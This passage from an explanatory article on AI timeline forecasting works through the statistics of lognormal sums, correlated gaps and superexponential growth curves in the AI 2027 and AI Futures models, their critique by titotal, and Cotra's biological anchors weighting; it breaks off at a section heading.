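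Multiplication is the easier case. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The product of independent lognormals is therefore lognormal, and its median is the product of their medians. A forecaster can widen each input's interval by multiplying the upper bound and dividing the lower bound by the same factor, without moving the median of the product.

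A wide interval also moves the date much less when the model uses the input's logarithm. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, measured on METR's tasks, ran from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end is 14,400 times the lower, but the model uses only the number of doublings needed to reach the horizon, which runs from 9.4 to 23.2. At 4.7 months per doubling, that takes 3.7 years at the low end and 9.2 years at the high end. The far narrower interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, moves the date by more because the model uses the doubling time itself, not its logarithm.

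When inputs are added instead, the median of the total can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose a project has two steps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 4 months. The median of each step is 2 months, so the medians add up to 4. If the steps are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, with totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 months, so the median total is 5. It is higher because a fast step takes one month less than the median and a slow step takes two months more, so a fast step does not fully offset a slow one.

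The same thing happens with lognormals, but the calculation is harder because, as Rook and Kerman explain, the sum of lognormals has no closed formula. A common shortcut, the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. R. I. Wilkinson used it at Bell Labs in the 1930s, and Fenton published it in 1960.

This example has six independent steps, each with median m and a log standard deviation of 1. The log standard deviation measures the spread of the logarithm, and a value of 1 gives each step an 80% interval from 0.28m to 3.6m.

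1. A lognormal with median m and log standard deviation σ has mean m·e^(σ²/2) and variance m²·e^(σ²)·(e^(σ²) − 1). With σ = 1, these are 1.65m and 4.67m².
2. Means always add, and so do the variances of independent quantities. The total has mean 9.89m and variance 28.0m².
3. The squared log standard deviation of the matching lognormal is ln(1 + variance/mean²), which is ln(1.286), or 0.252. Its log standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.50.
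4. Its median is the mean divided by √1.286, which is 8.7m.
5. For the 80% interval, divide and multiply the median by e^(1.28 × 0.50), or 1.9. This gives 4.6m to 16.6m.

A forecaster who adds the medians of the six steps gets 6m, which is well below the true median of the total. The error grows with the uncertainty of the steps. If each step had a log standard deviation of 0.5, the median of the total would be 6.6m.

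Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014) warn in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* that the approximation can be rather inaccurate when there are few terms or when each is very uncertain, especially in the tails. According to *Highly Accurate Log Skew Normal Approximation to the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015), it is acceptable in the upper tail, but other methods do better in the lower tail. In a timeline, the lower tail contains the early dates, so a modeller who cares about those dates should run a simulation.

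### When delays rise and fall together

The six steps above were independent, so a long first step did not change the odds of a long second one. At the other extreme, the steps could be perfectly correlated, so that if one took twice its median, all the others would too. The total would then be six times the length of a single step, with a median of exactly 6m and an 80% interval from 1.7m to 21.6m.

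If the steps are only partly correlated, the modeller adds a covariance term for each pair of steps to the variance in the second line of the calculation. When σ = 1 and the logarithms of any two steps have correlation ρ, each of the fifteen pairs adds 2m²·e·(e^ρ − 1).

| Correlation between steps | Median total | 80% interval | Chance of a total below 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8.7m | 4.6m to 16.6m | under 2% |
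| 0.7 | 6.8m | 2.2m to 20.7m | 17% |
| 1 (perfect) | 6.0m | 1.7m to 21.6m | 24% |

The mean total is 9.9m in every row. Independence delays the median and narrows the range, because with six separate draws some are usually long and some short. Together, these effects nearly eliminate very early dates. The chance that the steps take less than half the sum of their medians is under 2% if they are independent, compared with about one in six if their correlation is 0.7. A modeller who leaves out correlation to keep the model simple is still making a strong assumption, that the steps are independent.

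Delays in AI development probably have common causes. If AI systems generalise badly from the tasks they train on, every later ability will take longer, and a shortage of computing power would slow all of them too. On the other hand, work on one obstacle can partly remove the next, so a long first delay might leave less to do afterwards. The common causes seem more important, but nobody has a series of past cases from which to estimate how strongly the delays are correlated.

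### The gaps in AI 2027's second model

Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred model for AI 2027, benchmarks-and-gaps, adds up a series of delays. Each forecaster uses judgement to estimate when AI will roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. AI must then cross seven gaps in order, because each ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before.

The first gap is the growth in time horizon needed for month-long projects, which the model simulates from a doubling time. Lifland's median for this gap was 18 months, with an 80% interval from 2 to 144. The forecasters estimated the other six gaps directly, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives each forecaster's median, with the 80% interval in brackets.

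| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
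| Unknown difficulties | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

These intervals are very wide, with upper ends 8 to 56 times the lower ends in Lifland's column, so the median of the total should differ greatly from the sum of the medians. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym, worked mainly with the central values and calculated the 24.5 months in the table. The blogger noted that this was a simplification, since the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of the medians, and encouraged the forecasters to study how lognormal sampling affects their results.

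The result depends on how the gaps are correlated, which the model takes into account. For each run, it draws one normally distributed number per gap, with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. It then converts each number into a percentile and takes the value at that percentile of the gap's distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic correlate the gaps because they think the difficulties of achieving the various abilities are probably related. They do not explain why the coefficient should be 0.7 or why it should be the same for every pair. The price of running AI, for instance, might fall on schedule even if AI remained poor at working without feedback.

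Lifland's six gaps are too uneven and too wide for the Fenton–Wilkinson shortcut, but their total can be estimated numerically. Its median is about 30 months with the model's correlation of 0.7, and would be about 45 months if the gaps were independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the median would be exactly 24.5 months and the 80% interval would run from 4 to 151 months. So titotal's simplification understates the median by five or six months, and would have understated it by about twenty if the forecasters had treated the gaps as independent.

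The calendar date moves by less than these figures, because the model also assumes that AI speeds up the research as it improves. In most runs, a month of progress at the 2024 pace therefore takes less than a month of real time. By titotal's estimate, Lifland's median date would be four years later without that speed-up.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares a run using median inputs with the median of the full simulation and finds little difference in the date. But this check used the forecasters' first model, which multiplies a lognormal doubling time by a roughly normal number of doublings. They point out that the median of this product is slightly below the product of the medians. Their reply concentrates on that model and leaves aside the one that adds gaps, where the effect is much larger and in the opposite direction.

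The table also contains a mismatch like the one between 4.5 and 4.7 months. Lifland and Jurkovic state that the model builds each of these lognormals from the 80% interval alone, so the median is always the geometric mean of the ends. Because a lognormal has only two parameters, fitting it to the ends of the interval can discard a professional forecaster's own median. Lifland and Jurkovic's medians match the geometric means, but FutureSearch's do not. For working without feedback, FutureSearch gave a median of 18.3 months, while a lognormal with its interval has a median of 9.9. Across the six gaps, FutureSearch's stated medians add up to 62 months and the geometric means to 46.

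### Where the gap estimates came from

Lifland's reasoning about feedback shows the same problems within a single input. He guessed that removing the automatic scoring in RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months, that the full gap would be 2 to 10 times larger, and that progress on earlier gaps would leave 10% to 50% of it to cross. He reports that he used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine these ranges into roughly 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

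If the three ranges are 80% intervals of independent lognormals, their product has a median of 4.2 months and an interval from 0.7 to 27 months. If the lognormals are perfectly correlated, the median is still 4.2 months, but the interval widens to 0.2 to 90 months. The published estimate has a median of 6 months and an interval from 0.8 to 45 months, which matches neither case. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but a reader can't reproduce the estimate without knowing which distributions were used and how they were linked.

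A correlation coefficient cannot express every link between inputs. To estimate the delay for large codebases, Lifland assumed that time horizons would by then double about every 3 months. But the model already uses a 3-month doubling time when AI's time horizon is only about 2.5 hours. titotal calculated that, in runs where each doubling comes faster than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to 1.2 months by the time AI faced large codebases. The AI Futures Project conceded that the estimate might be inconsistent. A higher correlation would not fix this, because the delay is supposed to follow from the doubling time. The model would have to calculate the delay from the doubling time it drew in the same run.

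Mistakes in the central estimates can matter as much as the shapes of the inputs or the links between them. In December 2025 Lifland acknowledged that he had wrongly treated the requirement as a matter of speed and cost, instead of speed and the number of copies a company could run. The corrected reasoning gives 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months. More fundamentally, titotal objects that all the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them.

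### The published dates

In April 2025, the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2044, and FutureSearch's was 2032, with an interval from 2026 to after 2050. All three used the same model structure, so the five-year difference between Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's medians comes from their inputs.

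Lifland's single most likely year was 2027, but his median was the end of 2028. A long upper tail pulls the median later without moving the peak, and forecasters can truthfully quote either date. After Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his median moved to March 2030 and his 90th percentile to 2095, but 2027 remained one of the two most likely years.

Part of that revision only added uncertainty. Lifland had fixed the share of AI progress that comes from better software. Giving this share a distribution delayed the median by two months in the gaps model and three months in the simpler one. He also replaced a fixed rate at which doublings get faster with a distribution, which delayed both medians by a month. These effects are close to the limit of what 5,000 runs can measure, but all four were delays.

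All three forecasters also published overall forecasts, which were later than their results from this model by about a year for Jurkovic and FutureSearch and somewhat more for Lifland. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a commentary on the forecast, notes that it is hard to consider every factor when working within a model, and that the forecasters gave significant probability to a long delay caused by something outside the model. They made this adjustment without a formula, so its shape is also a matter of judgement.

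The AI Futures Project's next model replaced the separate gaps with a single optional gap, measured in effective compute, on top of the required time horizon. Forecasters no longer have to choose correlations among six guesses, but those who use the option must judge the median and spread of the whole delay at once.

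## The choice of growth curve in the AI 2027 model

A modeller who enters a single number for an input is still making a judgement about probability, because every other value gets a probability of zero. A modeller who uses only one growth curve likewise assigns zero probability to every other curve, however wide the input distributions are.

The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting methods depends heavily on the choice of growth curve. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to the level that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median for that level was 1.5 working months, and Lifland's was ten working years. The forecast date then depends on whether the doubling time changes along the way. For instance, going from one-month to two-month tasks might take less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

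Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a subexponential curve, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights, in the same order, were 50%, 40% and 10%. The forecasters later used the term "doubling difficulty growth factor", or d, for the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. The value of d is 1 for exponential growth, 0.9 for their superexponential curve and 1.1 for their subexponential curve.

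These weights give d a crude distribution with only three possible values. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching a horizon of ten working years takes 37 months if d is 0.9, 73 months if it is 1 and 168 months if it is 1.1. If nothing else were uncertain, Lifland's median would be 73 months, and raising the weight on superexponential growth from 45% to 51% would cut it to 37 months. In the real simulation, uncertainty about the other inputs smooths out this jump.

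AI's help with research speeds up progress on every curve, so even the "exponential" one grows faster than exponentially in calendar time, as titotal pointed out. The calculations below exclude this speedup unless otherwise noted.

### How the curve reaches infinity

Let T be the length of the first doubling. The second takes dT, the third d²T, and so on, so the first n doublings take

t = T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T

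Multiplying both sides by d gives the same series moved along by one term. Subtracting this from the original leaves only T − dⁿT on the right, so

t = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches T/(1 − d). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029.

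The table gives the number of months needed to reach each forecaster's required horizon, and an infinite one, from 15 minutes.

| d | 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | Ten working years (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 73 | never |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times Jurkovic's. Under exponential growth, this puts their forecast dates 28 months apart. The gap falls to under eight months if d is 0.9 and to about four months if d is 0.85. Choosing a low d therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the required horizon, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

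Solving the formula for n gives the time horizon H at any time t, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

H = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d)

With d = 0.9, the exponent is about −6.6. The horizon is about five working years after 36 months and about 470 working years after 40.5 months. After 45 months the term in brackets is negative, and the equation no longer gives a real number. When titotal entered the year 2030, the result was a complex number. titotal accepts that this does not by itself rule out the curve, which could still be a good approximation over a shorter period, but thinks a modeller needs strong evidence to choose a curve with such odd properties.

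### Different curves through the same points

In June 2025, titotal criticised Lifland and Jurkovic for fixing d at 0.9 without uncertainty or explanation, although it was one of the inputs that affected the date most. Lifland has since said on AXRP that the choice was crude and that 0.9 had seemed roughly reasonable. Giving d a distribution in May 2025 had delayed the median date by only a month, because a distribution centred near the old value mostly widens the range of dates. Moving the centre has a much larger effect. In the table, a change from 0.90 to 0.95 delays Lifland's date by 14 months.

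The critique also questioned the choice of equation, because "superexponential" describes any curve that grows faster than an exponential. To show how much the choice matters, titotal fitted two such curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 AI models in METR's data. One was AI 2027's curve without the research speedup. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", has growth that accelerates more gently, and its time horizon never becomes infinite. The two fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon is infinite on AI 2027's curve and only a few months on quadexp.

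Fitting AI 2027's curve to the data gives a d of about 0.916, close to the forecasters' guess of 0.9. This is some support for their guess if growth follows this equation, but the data give almost no reason to prefer the equation to its rival.

titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for trusting some of the data more than the rest, and noted when they reached the two forecasters' required horizons.

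| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's horizon | Lifland's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the fast 2024–2025 rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs and the research speedup | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| The gentler three-parameter curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
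| Exponential growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Fast growth that levels off at a horizon of ten hours | never | never |

The critic did not endorse any of these curves or consider them equally likely, and described the ten-hour ceiling as arbitrary. Some of the forecast dates have since passed. In August 2026, the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's forecasters were still more than a year away for even the less demanding Automated Coder. This counts against the fastest curves, but many of the others remain possible.

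The AI Futures Project agreed with the critique that forecasters can draw many different lines through the data. It also withdrew one of its arguments for superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the trend would look more superexponential if they accounted for companies now releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this adjustment makes the trend look less superexponential. If an old model was released seven months after completion and a new one only one month after, their completion dates are six months further apart than their release dates, so progress was slower than it looked.

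A graph on the AI 2027 website described each doubling of the time horizon as 15% easier than the last, when the model used 10%. titotal found that the curve did not match any version of the model. The AI Futures Project explained that the graph was a simplified illustration of the scenario, in which the 15% roughly accounted for AI's help with research. The project later discovered that the graph's code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon. It apologised and replaced the graph with one that also showed runs of the actual model.

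### The argument from infinite time horizons

The main disagreement is over how much weight superexponential growth deserves. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replied that it should have given such growth a weight of more than 45%. It defended the curve with arguments about long tasks rather than a closer fit to the data.

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth in the AI 2027 model starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by the time humans need for them. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has no longest task, so its time horizon is infinite. METR's researchers made a similar point in their original paper on time horizons. No exponential curve reaches infinity with a finite amount of effective compute, so if developers can build such an AI, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before they do.

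The 80% time horizon is infinite if the AI's success rate rises as tasks get longer, or if it falls but levels off above 80%. The horizon is finite if the rate eventually drops below 80%, even if only for tasks that would take humans a million years. The AI Futures Project thinks a finite horizon is substantially less likely, partly because its definition of the time horizon allows the AI more time and computing power for longer tasks, in proportion to what humans would need.

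Lifland tested the idea by imagining human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. They could attempt a task 100 times in the time an ordinary programmer needs for it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is above 80% whenever p is above 1.6%. For programmers who work a million times faster, p needs to be only 1.6 in a million to reach the same 80%.

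This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell when they have succeeded. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for long projects. A misleading specification that ruins one attempt will probably ruin all the others, and it may take years of use to find out whether a large system works as intended.

An AI can also outperform humans without succeeding at least 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic had raised this problem in a footnote to their April 2025 forecast. METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, so if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms every human. On AXRP, Filan gave an example based on how METR times its tasks. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than most people, yet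 its 50% time horizon on such tasks would be less than an hour. Lifland agreed that the definition can have unintuitive results, but said that few people had failed METR's tasks in practice. He prefers a definition in which the human always finishes eventually.

On the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each AI model's results, the success rate approaches zero for long enough tasks, however long the model's horizon is. Forecasters can test Lifland's theory, which predicts that these curves will become flatter with successive AI models, until the success rate no longer falls below 80% at any task length. He acknowledged that this does not seem to be happening yet. METR found that curves with the same steepness for every AI model predict best. This is also evidence against the theory, though weak, because the flattening might begin only at longer horizons.

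Even if the argument is right, it implies only that growth must eventually become superexponential. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until AI is near the point where the horizon becomes infinite, although it thinks a gradual change is more likely. The argument also doesn't imply that every doubling should be easier than the last by the same percentage. A modeller needs further reasons to start the acceleration today and to give d any particular value.

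### Whether long tasks share skills

The AI Futures Project's other argument provides such a reason. People complete long projects by making plans, dividing the work into parts, noticing mistakes and changing course. They use these skills repeatedly within a project and across many kinds of project. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to learn separately for each subject. An AI that can handle 1,000-year tasks may therefore need to learn little more to handle 2,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge.

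In an earlier, more specific version of the claim, the forecasters suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step contains roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the claim fits a d of 0.9. As titotal noted, the arithmetic works, but the forecasters had not measured the difficulty of either step.

The critic also gave a reason why later doublings could instead be harder, which would mean a d above 1. AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, and there are many more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might get through a week's programming by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience.

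Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support for the shared-skills argument for one kind of work. It argues that progress on software tasks whose results are easy to check is already well into superexponential growth, because an AI that can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes can work for as long as necessary. This is a judgement about recent AI systems, not an estimate of d. The conclusion may not extend to many other tasks, where, according to the same source, AI still makes poor decisions and has trouble recognising its own errors, so more time helps less.

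The late part of the curve is harder to defend. With d = 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. A critic in the online discussion asked what could cause such a jump, since a company's computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time and the model counts AI's help with research separately. One answer, based on the shared-skills argument, is that an AI at that level already has nearly all the skills it needs, so a small improvement affects tasks of every length. That is possible, but nobody has observed an AI near that level.

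### Whether the starting horizon should matter

The limit T/(1 − d) does not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that starts with a time horizon of a nanosecond reaches an infinite horizon on the same date as one that starts at 15 minutes. titotal reported that a Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. With that change, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

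Fifteen minutes is about 36 doublings above 15 nanoseconds. With T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the formula gives 44 months for those doublings. By then each doubling takes about three days, so the AI's time horizon grows from 15 minutes to ten working years in less than a month.

In reply, the AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's capability and not on the date. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then the previous doubling took 5 months. An AI that starts at 7.5 minutes should therefore have a T of 5 months, and its horizon reaches infinity after 50 months instead of 45. The same rule removes the absurd result for a start at 15 nanoseconds, because the first doubling then takes about 16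 years and the horizon reaches infinity after about 160 years.

This answer works well when the lower horizon belongs to a less capable AI, but less well when it comes from correcting a measurement. If METR discovered that it had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every AI model's horizon would halve. The observed time between doublings would stay the same, so there would be no reason to raise T from 4.5 months to 5. Lifland's date would be slightly later, because the AI would need one more doubling, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite would not change.

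The reply therefore answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date at which the curve reaches infinity still depends entirely on T and d. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time T runs from 2.5 to 9 months. With d = 0.9, the curve would reach infinity in 25 months at the low end of that interval and 90 months at the high end. If d could also be 0.85 or 0.95, the range widens to between 17 months and 15 years.

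### Lifland's blinded estimates

Lifland also tried to estimate d without knowing how his answers would affect the date. He judged how hard it would be for AI to progress between various pairs of time horizons, then worked out what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing that second step with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7.

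These numbers are easier to judge as statements about difficulty. One working week is 5.3 doublings above one hour, and 0.93 to the power 5.3 is 0.68. Lifland's first comparison therefore means that going from one to four weeks is about two-thirds as hard as going from one to four hours. One working year is 5.6 doublings above one week, and 0.7 to the power 5.6 is about 0.13. On this estimate, going from one to four years is less than a seventh as hard as going from one to four weeks.

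No single value of d fits both answers. Together they suggest a curve that bends slightly at first and much more sharply once tasks last for weeks or months, when Lifland expects planning and error correction to become most important. He tried other equations but found none that was both better and comparably simple. For the AI Futures Model, he kept the same type of curve and chose a median of 0.92 for d. He rejected 0.7 as the overall value because it fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

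Blinding stopped Lifland from adjusting his answers to get a date he already believed, but it did not make his intuitions accurate. It also did not cover the later steps, in which he reduced two very different estimates to one number. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 64 months if d is 0.93 and in 15 months if d is 0.7. Lifland called his estimates weak evidence, but thought them substantial compared with the little other evidence available.

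Lifland's earlier revision of the time-horizon model, in May 2025, had come closer to the growth curve that his answers suggest. Superexponential growth began immediately in only a quarter of runs. In most of the others it began later, and was more likely to begin as the horizon grew. The change delayed the median date by five months. titotal objected that Lifland had not explained why growth should begin to accelerate at those horizons. The shared-skills argument gives a general reason for a delay but no way to calculate when it should end.

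### What remained in the AI Futures Model

Lifland's view of the curve has much more weight in the AI Futures Model than it did in the 2025 forecast. On AXRP, he put about 90% on superexponential growth and 10% on exponential and subexponential growth combined. The 90% covers a wide range of values for d, some so close to 1 that they hardly change the forecast. With d = 0.99, for example, reaching a horizon of ten working years takes 68 months, compared with 73 under exponential growth.

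Giving more weight to superexponential growth brings the forecast date forward, yet the new model's dates were later than the old one's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the new model and gave a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the earlier forecast. The main reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The forecasters had also corrected a coding error that exaggerated this speedup. A change in a model's overall date can therefore hide a change in one assumption that would have moved the date in the opposite direction.

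The new model also defines d differently, measuring the difficulty of each doubling by the increase in effective compute it requires instead of the time it takes. If d is 0.92 and one doubling requires a tenfold increase in effective compute, the next requires about an 8.3-fold increase (10^0.92). This lets the modellers separate doublings that get easier from doublings that come sooner because companies are spending more on computing power and staff.

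The forecast date remained very sensitive to d. In a research note for METR that set out his own simpler model, Kwa reported that changing d alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A reader who set d to 1 in the December 2025 model got 2042, whereas Lifland's own inputs gave a median of late 2030.

These differences are much larger than in the simple calculation, where changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays the arrival of a ten-working-year horizon by less than three years. One reason is that growth in computing power and research staff slows in the larger model, which Lifland expects to happen within a few years unless AI has automated much of the economy by then. If d is low, AI reaches the milestone before the slowdown has much effect, but if d is 1, many of the doublings remain when the slowdown begins, and each takes longer.

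Users who disagree with the forecasters can set d to 1 or above. Kwa, who doubted that anyone could determine d, left time horizon out of his own model.

### Why more data on short tasks may not settle the value of d

A small difference in d has little effect over a few doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, three doublings take 13.5 months under exponential growth and 12.4 months with d = 0.92. Both figures fall well within the range of 10.5 to 16 months implied by METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, which is 107 to 161 days. The difference would be obvious after 16 doublings, but by then AI would be close to the horizon that Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs.

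The first doubling time is also hard to estimate from recent results. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February gives a doubling time of about seven months, but counting from the start of the AI 2027 simulation at the beginning of April gives about five. The AI Futures Project calculated four months because it counted about 3.2 months between April and GPT-5's release instead of 4.2. With d = 0.9, the choice between seven months and five moves the date of infinity by 20 months.

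Progress in early 2026 was faster than the long-run trend. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and thought that forecasts made only a month earlier were already much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours early that year. This faster progress would mean that d is below 1 only if doublings are getting easier. Growth may instead have moved to a faster but steady rate, or companies may be increasing computing power and research effort more quickly.

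The case for a low d concerns tasks much longer than those in the data. Lifland said on AXRP that his belief in eventual superexponential growth depends little on past results. He gives some weight to fitting them, but finds it odd to set d from data that would not change his mind about the curve's general shape. His position is consistent, since the skills that he thinks will make doublings easier matter most for tasks that take weeks or months. It also means that years of steady exponential growth on shorter tasks would not refute him.

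Suppose, for example, that every doubling takes exactly 4.5 months until the time horizon reaches one working month of 160 hours, which takes 42 months. The next doubling also takes 4.5 months, but each one after that takes 30% less time than the last, in line with Lifland's estimate of 0.7 for longer tasks. The time horizon becomes infinite 57 months from the start, almost the same date as on a curve with a constant d of 0.92. For most of that period, the trend in METR's results would be perfectly exponential.

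Results on tasks that take people weeks or months would be more informative but are hard to obtain. Lifland considers METR's current task set basically saturated, meaning that the best AI systems already succeed at too many of the tasks for the results to show much further progress. To extend the set, METR would have to design longer tasks and either pay skilled people to spend weeks or months on each one or estimate how long each would take a person.

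## Weights on rival hypotheses in the biological anchors model

When Lifland gave 45%, 45% and 10% to three growth curves, he combined three forecasts into one. The result is a mixture: several hypotheses, each with its own probability distribution, joined by weights that a person chooses. If hypothesis 1 has weight w₁ and gives probability P₁(t) that the milestone arrives by date t, and so on for the others, the mixture's probability is

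P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t) + …

In a simulation, the computer picks a hypothesis at random, using the weights as odds, and then draws a value from that hypothesis's distribution.

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Nobody knew how many FLOP such a training run would need, so she looked for biological quantities that might indicate the answer.

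Earlier forecasters had based their predictions on one anchor at a time. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec used the number of operations the brain performs per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and eleven years later revised the date to 2040. Cotra used six anchors and gave each a weight.

### The six anchors

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Cotra's median for this anchor is higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because engineers' first versions are usually less efficient than nature's. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

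Three more anchors assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, running at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the network needs before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt. Short horizons last from a second to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to about 32 years. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds. With about 10¹⁴ training samples of that length, training takes 10¹⁶ × 3×10⁴ × 10¹⁴, or 3×10³⁴ FLOP. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons and brain-like computing power, but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, so it requires less training data.

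Before weighting the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability on amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if so little were enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted amounts from there up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

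Cotra set the weights largely from the top down. She gave 90% to the proposition that, with the algorithms of 2020, the evolution anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough. She thought 75% defensible too, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or less. She gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor's amount or less, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. She split the 80 percentage points among five anchors: 30 for the medium-horizon anchor, which she found most likely, 20 for the short-horizon, 15 for the long-horizon, 10 for the genome and 5 for the lifetime anchor. She gave the lifetime anchor so little because machines need many more examples than people do to learn a task.

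The last 10% of the probability covers the case where the requirement exceeds all six anchors. Cotra assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. She said the division among the anchors depends on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person.

Epoch AI summarises the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. These are dates by which a developer could afford the training run, and building and deploying the AI might take longer.

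### From weights to dates

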